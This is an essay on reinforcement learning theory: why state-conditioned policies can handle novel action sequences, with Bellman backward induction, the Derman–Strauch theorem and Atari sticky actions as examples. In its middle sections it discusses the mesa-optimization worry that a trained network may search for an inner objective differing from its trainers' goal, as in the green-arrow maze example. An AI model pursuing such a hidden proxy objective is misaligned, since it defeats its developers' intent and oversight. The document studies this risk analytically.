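# State-conditioned policies and the combinatorics of action sequences

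## The argument from new action sequences, and the reply

A state-conditioned policy is a rule that picks each action based only on the present situation. A chess player who judges the current board and ignores how the game got there is roughly following one. Such rules are central to the theory of sequential decisions and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding good outcomes.

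One question in AI safety is whether trained systems search through possible plans internally. A long task allows an astronomical number of action sequences, so a system that does well at long tasks must keep producing new ones. One might conclude that stored reactions cannot be enough and that the system must search. The reply is that a state-conditioned policy only has to choose the next action, not a whole sequence.

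### A small task

A robot stands in the bottom-left cell of a five-by-five grid. It has 20 moves to reach a charger in the top-right cell, and at each move it tries to go up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so each move has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the robot where it was.

The robot's cell is its *state*: a description of the situation that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to what happens next. Its *history* is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions in the task, here 20. A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces together: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The name comes from the condition that T needs only the current state and action. Adding the earlier ones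 would not change the probability:

Pr(s_{t+1} | s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) = T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

A *policy* is a rule that chooses actions based on whatever information the agent has. It is state-conditioned, or Markov, if the choice depends only on the current state and possibly the time step, and *stationary* if the choice depends only on the state. "Go right until the wall, then go up" is a stationary policy for the robot. The robot needs eight successful moves out of 20 to reach the charger, and with this much slipping it fails about four times in a billion. As a table, a stationary policy for this task has 24 entries, one for each cell except the charger's. There are 4^20 possible 20-move sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

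### Why it matters whether a system searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*.

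The safety worry is that the objective inside such a network may differ from the one its trainers used. Evan Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP in which developers train a system on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then run it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A system that learned to seek the arrow will navigate the larger maze skilfully but stop at the arrow instead of the exit. In training, it would have behaved exactly like a system that had learned to seek the exit, and a set of heuristics with no internal objective could have behaved the same way. Researchers cannot distinguish these systems by their behaviour in training, so they want other grounds for predicting which kind training will produce.

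Hubinger and colleagues hedge the link between search and danger. They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### The argument and the reply as premises

An opposite of internal search is a *reactive policy*, which produces its action without comparing possible futures. The novelty argument aims to show that reactive policies fail on long tasks:

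1. With |A| actions available at each of H steps, there are |A|^H action sequences.
2. Training samples a vanishing share of them, so nearly every sequence that a long task calls for in use is new.
3. Stored reactions serve only what training sampled.
4. Therefore a system that succeeds on long tasks must search internally.

The arithmetic is correct. If the robot's task is extended to 100 moves, there are about 1.6 × 10^60 possible sequences, and a trillion training episodes would cover less than one part in 10^48 of them.

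The argument as stated here is a reconstruction. The closest published version is by Barnett and Gillen (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* describes hard tasks, such as curing cancer, as ones that need many actions and where only a "very small set of action sequences" succeeds. It argues that an AI cannot have memorized a strategy for every obstacle, since there could be arbitrarily many, and so must calculate strategies as it meets obstacles. This resembles the novelty argument, except that the obstacles are new rather than the action sequences. The paper mentions sequences only to show that success is rare, and rarity alone does not make search necessary. For example, on a dry floor with exactly eight moves, only 70 of the robot's 65,536 sequences reach the charger,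 roughly one in a thousand, yet the rule "right, then up" finds one of them every time.

Premise 2 also has a gap. Sampling only a small share of the possible sequences does not guarantee that the sequences met in use are new. In a deterministic world where every episode starts from the same place, a deterministic policy produces the same sequence every time. New sequences have to come from chance, varied starting points or changes in the task. The slippery floor produces some, so the premise can be accepted for the sake of argument.

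The reply, set out in the same way:

1. There are |A|^H action sequences. Granted.
2. Training samples a vanishing share of them. Granted.
3. A state-conditioned policy stores its reactions by state, so a reaction learned in a state serves every sequence that passes through that state. **This denies premise 3 of the novelty argument, read as a claim about sequences.**
4. Therefore every reaction in a new sequence can be an old one. Success depends on what the policy does across the states it meets, and |A|^H does not settle that.

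Under "right, then up", the robot may slip any number of times on the bottom row and in the right-hand column, so its successful episodes contain 91 different action sequences, but it acts in only eight cells. A training run that fixed the correct action in those eight cells has prepared the robot for all 91 sequences, including those that never occurred in training. Ignoring the route does no harm here because different routes lead to the same cell.

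Storing reactions by state also changes what there is to learn. The grid has 4^24 stationary policies, about 280 trillion, which is more than the number of sequences, so a learner that had to try whole policies would be no better off than one that tried whole sequences. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* explains that a method that learns what to do in each state can need time and memory that grow linearly or polynomially with the number of states, instead of exponentially.

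This reply removes one reason to expect internal search, but gives no reason to expect its absence. It also depends on assumptions about the states. Its fourth step does not help if the states met in use are themselves new, or if the agent's input is not really a state.

OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, may be an example of a system doing a long task without much search. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it ran on a large collection of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. This is weak evidence, because he was speculating about internals that are hard to inspect.

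### What Hubinger and colleagues count

The best-known argument for expecting learned search is based on what Hubinger and colleagues call optimization power, not on action sequences. They measure it in bits. Each halving of the set of candidates counts as one bit, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten. They suppose that any given level of performance needs some minimum number of bits. Those bits can come from training, which tunes the network's reactions in advance, or from the network itself, which can search once it receives the particular problem.

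Their toy model divides the work. An environment consists of N different task instances, each requiring a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search on each instance costs f(x) of those bits, and whatever remains goes into tuning reactions, spread over all N instances. Each instance therefore receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

and training is supposed to pick the x that makes this total largest, without spending more than P. Search escapes the division by N because the network does it afresh on whichever instance it faces.

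Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Instances N | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 999.975 | 1,000.025 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search is hardly worth building for one instance, but with a thousand instances the whole budget goes into it. Until the budget runs out, the best x is the point at which one more bit of search would require giving up N bits of training, so more instances justify putting more of the budget into the search procedure.

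The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. A commenter on the forum version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that the language model GPT-2 does well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. When instances share structure like that, tuning on one helps with the others, and dividing by N exaggerates the disadvantage of relying on reactions. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* itself notes that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

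Their second argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. They imagine a training environment with a single maze. If the maze is long enough, listing every turn takes more space than writing a general maze-solver, so a training process that favours short programs might produce the solver even though N is one. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a 2022 post, argues that ordinary training fixes the amount of computation and does not select strongly for short descriptions. Search then uses computation and memory that could have gone into better reactions. The post makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. That seems right, and it makes the compression argument much weaker for networks with a fixed amount of computation per action.

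Hubinger and colleagues list other conditions that affect whether a model learns to search. Tasks that involve predicting people may make learned search more likely, since people are often optimizers and the model might be able to reuse the machinery for reasoning about them. Large model capacity and memory carried between steps should also make it more likely, while a penalty on running time or search that engineers have built in by hand should make it less likely. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search procedure through small changes that mostly improve performance. A purely tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

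None of these conditions involves |A|^H, so the reply does not automatically answer them. Suppose the robot's grid has interior walls, with the horizon unchanged. There are 40 edges between neighbouring cells, and each may or may not carry a wall, so there are 2^40 possible layouts, including many that shut the robot in. The layout affects where a move leads, so it has to be part of the state. There are about 1.1 trillion layouts, the same as the number of 20-move sequences. The reply deals with the number of sequences but not the number of layouts, because a robot in an unfamiliar layout is in a state it has never visited.

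A game proposed in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* shows the difference between new states and new action sequences even more clearly. On each of ten turns, a player adds "A" or "B" to a string, and SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the string with its hash. The first bit of the final string decides who wins. The commenter offered this as a task where heuristics seemingly cannot replace tree search. But if the game always starts from an empty string, there are only 1,023 decision positions, and a table can list the best move for each. The commenter's other version has one player and a random starting string, which makes the table useless even though there are still 1,024 action sequences. The pressure towards search comes from new states with no usable pattern, not from the number of action sequences.

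AI researchers had a similar dispute decades earlier. Some had proposed giving robots "universal plans", which Ginsberg, in his 1989 critique *Universal Planning*, defined as arbitrary functions from situations to primitive actions. These are stationary state-conditioned policies. He pointed out that a robot with n independent on-off sensors faces 2^n situations, so with a on-off actuators it has (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. There are at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits of g logic gates, far too few to implement all those plans unless g is on the order of 2^n. With thirty sensors, that is roughly a billion gates. He concluded that an agent needs to do some reasoning at run time.

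This calculation does not depend on the horizon, so the reply does not apply to it. The calculation's weakness is that it concerns a typical function, and useful plans are not typical. One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 362,880 situations to provide for. David Chapman's response, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes a reactive system named Blockhead that solves the problem efficiently. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, treated the matter as a tradeoff between memory and time and defended using more memory.

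### What a policy takes in, and how it computes

Two claims tend to be confused in these arguments: that a policy takes only the current state as its input, and that it computes its action without search. The reply relies on the claim about input, but the novelty argument's conclusion is about computation.

Whether a policy is state-conditioned is a separate question from whether it searches. A chess program that runs a fresh tree search on every position is state-conditioned, while a telephone menu that looks up the caller's last three key presses in a table uses part of the history without searching. Ginsberg kept the two questions apart. He assumed that some function u described the agent's behaviour, and asked whether to store u explicitly or supply a method for computing u(s), such as "invoke the planner". So the reply could be entirely correct about a network that searches in every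 state it meets. Finding out whether real networks do this requires experiments on their internals.

Planning can also happen before the policy runs. *Introductions*, from the University of Alberta's RL Theory lecture notes, defines planning as computing plans, policies or single actions by interacting with a model. An engineer can run a planner once, fill in the robot's 24 entries and switch the planner off. The robot then looks up only the entry for its current cell, but the planner accounted for everything that follows when it computed that entry.

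*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, describes phone-operating agents that react only to the current screen as "blind on long-horizon tasks". That may well be true of them, but the cause could be missing information, since a screen often doesn't show the full state.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, avoid that difficulty by using a fully visible, deterministic environment. They define a policy as a map from states to actions, and they prove that a "step-wise greedy" policy, which always takes the action with the highest local score, can do arbitrarily badly at any horizon of two or more. In their experiments with an eight-billion-parameter language model, accuracy fell quickly as the required number of steps grew, but more slowly when the agent looked ahead. They attribute the failure to a score that leaves out later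 consequences. Stored reactions can take those consequences into account, and Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning done offline and embedded in a model's parameters. Their proof compares the greedy policy with the best available policy, which by their definition is also a map from states to actions.

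## Why different routes to the same state need no separate treatment

In a Markov decision process, remembering the whole route does not increase the maximum reward an agent can expect if it already knows the current state and the time step. This result dates from the beginnings of dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method for problems with many successive decisions. The reply to the novelty argument depends on it.

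Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described the classical approach to problems that require a sequence of decisions, which is to list every feasible sequence, compute the return from each, and pick the largest. He thought this demanded too much information, since a rule that gives the next decision in terms of the current state is enough to act on. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with two decisions at each of ten stages. Choosing the whole sequence at once is a problem in twenty variables, but deciding only what to do at each stage, given the current state, should reduce it to a problem in two.

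### Folding the tree into a graph

The robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a ten-by-ten grid with a dry floor. After four moves it may have followed any of 256 action sequences, but it can only be in one of 15 cells. A tree of action sequences grows by a factor of four with every move, while a graph of states never has more than 100 nodes per time step, one for each cell.

Merging two branches is only safe if they have the same future. To see that they do, suppose the robot is in state s at time t after some history h. Let W_t(h) be the largest expected reward it can still collect under any policy, including policies that consult h. The claim is that W_t(h) depends only on s. The proof works backwards from the end:

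1. After the last decision there is nothing left to collect, so W_H(h) = 0 for every history.
2. Suppose the claim holds at time t + 1, so that the best remaining reward there is some function V_{t+1} of the state alone. An action a at time t earns r(s, a), leads to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and leaves V_{t+1}(s′) to collect. None of these quantities depends on how the robot reached s. The best action and its value are therefore the same for every history that ends in s.

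Step 2 is the *Bellman equation* in words. In symbols:

V_t(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ], with V_H(s) = 0

V_t(s) is the *value* of state s at time t. Choosing at random among several actions cannot improve on it, because an average is never larger than the largest number averaged. The idea behind the equation, which Bellman called the principle of optimality, is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to.

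The proof assumes that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and that the objective is an expected sum of single-step rewards. If the objective depends on the whole path, for example by penalizing the variance of the total reward, the state may need extra information. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) therefore adds a second component to the state.

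### Backward induction on a ten-by-ten grid

Backward induction solves the Bellman equation by computing the value of every state at the last time step, then at each earlier step in turn. At each state it also records the action that achieves the maximum, and these actions form the policy. Atanasov's *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm* gives the algorithm and proves by induction that the resulting policy is optimal.

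The robot has 100 moves on the ten-by-ten grid, with the charger in the top-right cell and the floor as slippery as before. Each move that begins away from the charger costs 1, and the robot stays at the charger once it arrives. The total cost is the number of moves the robot takes to reach the charger, or 100 if it never does.

With one move left, every cell except the charger costs 1 whatever the robot does. With two moves left, the cells next to the charger offer a real choice. Moving towards the charger costs 1 now and, one time in ten, another 1 afterwards, so the expected cost is 1.1. Any other move costs 2. Working further back gives these expected costs:

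| Moves left | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away | Far corner, 18 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.19 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.111 | 2.218 | 3.271 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.111 | 2.222 | 3.333 | 20 |

The entry 2.19, for example, is 1 for the move, plus 0.9 × 1.1 for the case where the robot advances, plus 0.1 × 2 for the case where it slips. Calculating each row requires only the row above it. With one move left, all directions are equally good for a robot in the far corner. Each further row extends the charger's effect on the values by one cell, so with 100 moves left the effect covers the whole grid, and the robot in the corner has a definite reason to go up or right.

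The whole calculation requires 40,000 evaluations of the expression in brackets (100 cells × 4 actions × 100 time steps), each involving at most two possible next cells. By comparison, there are 1.6 × 10^60 action sequences, and doubling the horizon would square that number while only doubling the number of evaluations. Even the best fixed sequence could not respond to a slip.

### There are not fewer policies than plans

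This saving occurs even though these examples have at least as many policies as sequences. On the five-by-five grid, stationary policies outnumbered 20-move sequences. Here, a 100-move sequence and a stationary policy for the 100 cells each take 200 bits to write down, two per move or cell, so there are 4^100 of each. If the policy may also depend on the time step, its table has 10,000 entries, and there are about 4 × 10^6020 such policies.

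Atanasov gives a smaller example with 10 states, 10 possible controls, a horizon of 4 and a known starting state. An *open-loop* plan fixes all the controls in advance, so there are 10^4 possible plans. A *closed-loop* policy chooses each control after observing the current state. It specifies one control for the starting state and one for each of the 10 states at each of the three later stages, 31 in all, so there are 10^31 possible policies. But backward induction finds the best of them in 310 operations.

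The figure of 310 is 31 × 10, because the algorithm compares ten controls for each of the 31 entries and keeps the best. It can handle each entry separately because, given the values of the next stage, the best control in one state does not depend on the controls chosen in other states at the same stage. Comparing whole policies would mean comparing 10^31 of them. The RL Theory notes make the same point about stationary policies in discounted problems. With S states and A actions, there are A^S deterministic stationary policies, but dynamic programming finds an optimal one in time polynomial in S, A and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

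So the number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty, for policies as much as for sequences.

### Learning from other routes

Backward induction assumes the agent already knows the transition probabilities. A system in training has to learn from experience, and it benefits from merging routes because evidence from one route counts for the others.

On a dry ten-by-ten grid there are 48,620 shortest routes from the corner to the charger. Of these, 17,640 pass through the cell in the fifth column and fifth row, because there are 70 ways to reach that cell and 252 ways to continue from it (70 × 252 = 17,640). A learner that treats each sequence separately must handle all 17,640 as different cases. A learner that stores what it knows by state can learn once what follows that cell, from whichever arrivals it observes, and apply it to all 70 ways of getting there.

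Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much this sharing helps. They compared two ways of estimating the value of a state from recorded episodes under a fixed policy. The direct method, Monte Carlo, averages the total reward that followed visits to the state. *Temporal difference learning* uses the immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next state, so its estimate for one state draws on every episode that passed through the states after it.

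The main example is a shop testing 100 designs for a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy. The direct method estimates a design's sales rate only from people who saw that design. Temporal difference learning multiplies the design's own click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from visitors from all 100 designs.

For a state s, their theorem depends on how often routes to a later state s′ have passed through s. They define the coupling coefficient

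C(s, s′) = (expected visits to s′ that come after a visit to s) / (expected visits to s′)

and average it over the later states, giving more weight to states that s often leads to and where a lot of randomness remains. With enough data, the mean squared error of temporal difference learning, divided by that of the direct method, equals this average. If all routes to the later states go through s, the ratio is 1 and there is no gain.

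Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 of the shop's visitors clicks on any design and one in 20 of those who click buys. The formula then gives a ratio of about 0.057, so the direct method would need roughly 17 times as many visitors to be equally accurate.

To choose an action, a learner must estimate how much better one option is than another, and temporal difference learning's advantage over the direct method can be even larger for this comparison. If two routes meet, everything after that point is the same for both and cancels out. Cheikhi and Russo prove that temporal difference learning's error in such a comparison is bounded by a quantity proportional to the *trajectory crossing time*, roughly how long two routes take to reach a common state, while the direct method's error generally grows with the horizon. In a simulated process with five states per layer and 2,000 recorded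 episodes, temporal difference learning had about a fifth of the direct method's error for the value of a single state at horizon 120. For the difference between two states, it did up to 100 times better. Its error in the difference stayed constant as the horizon grew, while the direct method's rose linearly.

This answers the novelty argument better than the 40,000 evaluations do, because it concerns learning. A longer task does not necessarily require more evidence to compare two actions, provided both soon lead to the same state. In another of their simulations, routes from different starting states stayed separate until a chosen step, and the later that step was, the smaller the gain. When the routes met only at the end of the episode, the two methods gave identical estimates.

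The gain also depends on what the state includes. If the shop records the state as "checkout, having seen design 37" instead of "checkout", routes from different designs never meet, and temporal difference learning does no better than the direct method. At the extreme, an agent can use its entire history as its state, which always satisfies the Markov condition but turns the graph back into a tree in which nearly every node is new. A state can also leave out too much. If buyers at the checkout behave differently depending on the design they saw, the pooled estimate is biased.

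These results apply to tables with a separate entry for each state. A neural network also generalizes between similar states, which could help or hurt. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to learn a representation that discards the right amount of information.

### When the policy needs a clock

Backward induction produces a policy with a separate entry for each state at each time step. The time step does not matter in the charger example, because moving towards the charger is always at least as good as any other action, but it does matter in other tasks with a fixed deadline.

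Suppose the robot is in a slippery corridor with four moves in total. A prize worth 1 lies one cell to its left and a prize worth 10 lies three cells to its right, and the episode ends when it takes either. It should start by going right. If its first move slips, it should still go right, because it has a 0.729 probability of succeeding three times in a row, which gives an expected reward of 7.29. If its first two moves both slip, it can no longer reach the large prize from the same cell, so it should go left. The best action in that cell depends on how many moves remain, and a deterministic stationary policy cannot go right in one case and left in the other.

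The time step doesn't matter when the future looks the same from every point in time. This happens in *discounted* problems, which have no deadline and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. We can interpret γ = 0.99 as a one per cent chance that the episode ends at each step, so the expected remaining time is the same however long the robot has been going. Atanasov notes in *Markov Decision Processes* that optimal policies become stationary as the horizon goes to infinity.

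For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites the standard result that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The RL Theory notes prove it by showing that the optimal value function satisfies

v*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ]

and that any policy choosing a maximizing action in each state is optimal from every state at once. The time index has gone, so the same action is best whenever the agent visits the state. To compute v*, one can apply the right-hand side again and again, starting from zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, about 920 passes over the states bring every value to within 0.01 of the optimum.

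The restriction to finitely many actions ensures that a best action exists. If action number a earns 1 − 1/a, for a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, no action is best because the next one always earns more.

### The Derman–Strauch theorem

The results so far concern optimal policies. Trained systems are rarely optimal, so these results leave open whether a mediocre agent with a memory can do things that no state-conditioned policy can match. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved a theorem that covers every policy, optimal or not. They were studying long-run average criteria with added constraints, such as a limit on how often the agent may use a certain action. The best rule in such problems may not be stationary, and they wanted to know whether it would have to depend on past states and actions.

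The theorem starts from a fixed initial state and an arbitrary policy π, which may depend on the entire history and may choose at random. Let p_t(s, a) be the probability that, under π, the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a, and let p_t(s) be the probability that it is in s at time t. Then there is a Markov policy π′, which may choose at random and may depend on the time step, with the same probabilities p_t(s, a) for every state, action and time.

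The construction is simple. Whenever π′ is in state s at time t, it takes each action as often as π does on average when π is in s at time t:

π′_t(a | s) = p_t(s, a) / p_t(s)

If p_t(s) is zero, the choice is arbitrary, since neither policy reaches s at time t. We write p′ for the probabilities under π′ and prove that p′ equals p by induction on t.

1. **The start.** Both policies begin in the same state, so p′_0(s) = p_0(s).
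2. **From states to actions.** Suppose that p′_t(s) = p_t(s). Then p′_t(s, a) = p′_t(s) π′_t(a | s) = p_t(s) × p_t(s, a) / p_t(s) = p_t(s, a).
3. **From actions to the next states.** The probability of being in s′ at time t + 1 under π′ is the sum of p′_t(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) over all states and actions. By step 2 this equals the sum of p_t(s, a) T(s′ | s, a), which is p_{t+1}(s′).
4. **Repeat.** Steps 2 and 3 carry the equality from each time step to the next.

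Step 3 uses the Markov condition. Many histories of π may end in state s with action a, and the proof adds their probabilities before multiplying by T. This would be invalid if the next state also depended on which history had occurred.

Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020) explain in *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* that equal probabilities at each time are enough for most purposes, because the main performance criteria, including expected discounted cost and average cost per unit of time, depend only on those probabilities. They extend the theorem to systems that can change state at any moment, where the equality still holds as long as the process under π′ makes only finitely many jumps in any finite interval.

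### What the replacement policy changes

The theorem preserves the probabilities at each time step, but not the probabilities of whole paths. Suppose the robot is back in the corner of a dry grid. It tosses a coin to decide whether to go right or up, then makes the other move. Either way, it reaches the cell diagonally next to the corner. Its third move repeats its first, so it has to remember which route it took.

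At that diagonal cell the robot goes right half the time and up half the time. The replacement policy therefore tosses a second coin there, and the paths come out differently:

| Path | Robot with memory | Markov replacement |
|---|---|---|
| right, up, right | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| right, up, up | 0 | 1/4 |
| up, right, right | 0 | 1/4 |
| up, right, up | 1/2 | 1/4 |

At each of the three time steps, the two robots have the same probability of being in a given cell and taking a given action there. Suppose a robot earns 1 for going right from the corner, 1 for going right from the diagonal cell, and nothing otherwise. The expected total reward is then 1 for both robots. The robot with memory gets either 2 or 0, while the replacement gets 1 half the time, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. This difference matters to someone who cares about risk, but not to someone who cares only about expected reward.

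Half of the replacement's episodes follow action sequences that the robot with memory never produces, yet the replacement's expected reward is no lower. This contradicts the novelty argument that an unfamiliar sequence is a problem in itself. Every action in these new sequences is one that the robot with memory also took in the same cell at the same time.

The replacement also depends on where episodes start. Suppose an agent remembers which room it started in, and turns left in the hallway if it started in room A and right if it started in room B. The replacement for episodes from A always turns left there, and the one for episodes from B always turns right, so no single Markov policy matches the agent from both rooms. The RL Theory notes give the same warning about stationary policies. Optimal policies don't have this problem, because backward induction finds one policy that is best from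 every starting state.

The replacement policy may still be hard to find or take a lot of computation to run. Its construction uses the probabilities p_t(s, a), which come from the original policy, so anyone building it needs the original or data from it. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a network would search to compute π′_t(a | s). It shows only that, when the state is Markov, a policy doesn't need memory of the route to achieve a given level of expected reward.

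### Matching a policy without a clock

Derman and Strauch's replacement may need to know the time step. Wu (2022), in *MDPs and (PO)MDPs*, removes that requirement for discounted problems with finitely many actions, by matching a total over time instead of matching each time step separately. The total is the *occupancy* of a state and action, the expected number of times the agent visits the state and takes the action, with visits at time t weighted by γ^t:

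μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t p_t(s, a)

Expected discounted reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected reward. The stationary replacement chooses action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / μ(s), where μ(s) is the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions.

The proof is a matter of bookkeeping. Visits to a state come either from episodes that start there or from transitions out of other states, so the original policy's occupancy satisfies

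μ(s′) = (probability of starting in s′) + γ Σ_{s, a} μ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a)

By construction, μ(s, a) is μ(s) times the replacement's probability of choosing a in s. Substituting this product for μ(s, a) shows that μ satisfies the same equation as the replacement's own occupancy. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two occupancies are equal.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) generalized the result to infinite sets of states and actions and to problems without discounting. It requires the occupancy to be *σ-finite*, meaning that the states divide into countably many groups, each with a finite expected number of visits. This always holds when γ is below 1. Without discounting it can fail, for example if an agent keeps returning to the same state forever, and then there may be no Markov policy with the same occupancy.

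A single state with two actions, "continue" and "stop", illustrates the theorem. Suppose a policy continues nine times and then stops. Without discounting, its stationary replacement continues with probability 0.9 at every step, because nine of the original policy's ten actions are "continue". Both policies average ten actions per episode, but the original always takes exactly ten, while the replacement stops at once in a tenth of its episodes and takes exactly ten in only about 4 per cent. The replacement depends on the discount factor, and with γ = 0.9 it would continue with a probability of about 0.94.

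The replacement is useless to someone who needs exactly ten repetitions. For them, the state would have to include the number of repetitions so far.

Laroche and colleagues are mainly interested in training data. Much of the theory of learning from recorded data assumes that one Markov policy generated it, which is often false. Medical records, for instance, combine the decisions of many doctors with different habits. Their theorem shows that a single Markov policy could have produced the same occupancy, so many results proved for Markov data carry over. They warn that this may not help methods that learn from whole trajectories, such as the Decision Transformer. It learns which actions tend to precede high total rewards, so it depends on which steps occur together in the same episode.

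## What feedback adds to a fixed plan

An open-loop plan is a list of actions u_0, u_1, …, u_{H−1} fixed in advance. A closed-loop policy chooses the action π_t(s_t) at time t, after observing the state s_t.

The best closed-loop policy is always at least as good as the best plan, because the set of policies includes all the plans. A policy can copy any plan by ignoring the state and using only the time step, with π_t(s) = u_t for every s. It needs the time step because a plan may pass through a cell twice and do something different each time. A badly trained policy can still do worse than a good plan, and some of the robots described below did.

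A fixed plan can match a policy when the dynamics are known and deterministic and the start state is fixed. The agent can then simulate its policy beforehand. It records π_0(s_0), works out the resulting state s_1, records π_1(s_1), and so on. The finished list of actions earns exactly the same reward as the policy. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2 handout* (2025) explains that the earlier actions already determine the state, so delaying the choice has no advantage. If the robot might start in either of two cells, however, it would have to use the same list for both.

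Chance can also give feedback an advantage over a fixed plan. Atanasov describes a two-game chess match that goes to sudden death if the scores are level. In each game the player can play boldly, winning with probability 0.45 and otherwise losing, or timidly, drawing with probability 0.9 and otherwise losing. A player who must choose the style for both games in advance wins the match at most 43 per cent of the time. A player who starts boldly and then plays timidly only when ahead wins 54 per cent of the time.

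### Fifty moves along a corridor

A robot has to travel 50 cells along a corridor to its charger. The corridor has ten straight stretches of five moves each, with a right-angled turn after each stretch. Each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. A blind plan of exactly 50 moves works only if none of them fails, which has probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent.

A state-conditioned policy has one entry per cell, giving the direction of the next cell. After a failed move the robot is still in the same cell, so the policy chooses the same move again. It doesn't have to detect the failure or remember it. The robot arrives if at least 50 of its moves succeed:

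| Moves allowed | Probability that the state-conditioned policy arrives |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 55 | 52% |
| 60 | 97% |
| 70 | 99.9997% |

With exactly 50 moves, the policy is no better than the blind plan because it has no spare moves to repeat anything. With 70 moves, its successful episodes contain about 30 million different action sequences, and the same 50 entries produce all of them.

A blind plan can use the extra moves too. In UMBC's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2016), as in many grid problems, a robot that tries to move into a wall stays where it is. A plan can include seven moves along each stretch instead of five, because any surplus moves do nothing. The robot then completes a stretch if at least five of the seven moves succeed. The probability of this is 97.4 per cent for one stretch and 77 per cent for all ten.

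That is far better than 0.5 per cent, but the plan still fails almost one time in four, while the policy fails about three times in a million with the same 70 moves. The plan has to allot two spare pushes to each stretch in advance, whereas the policy uses spare moves wherever failures occur. The plan also depends on the walls, because in an open field surplus pushes would carry the robot past its turn.

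### Memorized Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning agents. In its original version, each game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute treats its whole history of actions and observations as its state. Because the games are deterministic, it needs to try an action only once in each state to learn exactly what the action leads to. It stores these histories in a tree and follows the best path it has found, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

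To defeat this kind of memorization, they introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the last one it executed. They trained the Brute with and without sticky actions, and did the same for DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the last few screen images. These are the average scores at the end of 50 million frames of training:

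| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The novelty argument holds for the Brute. It stores everything by history, and sticky actions keep putting it in histories it has never seen, where it has nothing stored to use. DQN meets just as many new sequences, yet its score never changed by more than 11 per cent. The effect is sometimes larger. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and a stronger successor, although both still learn.

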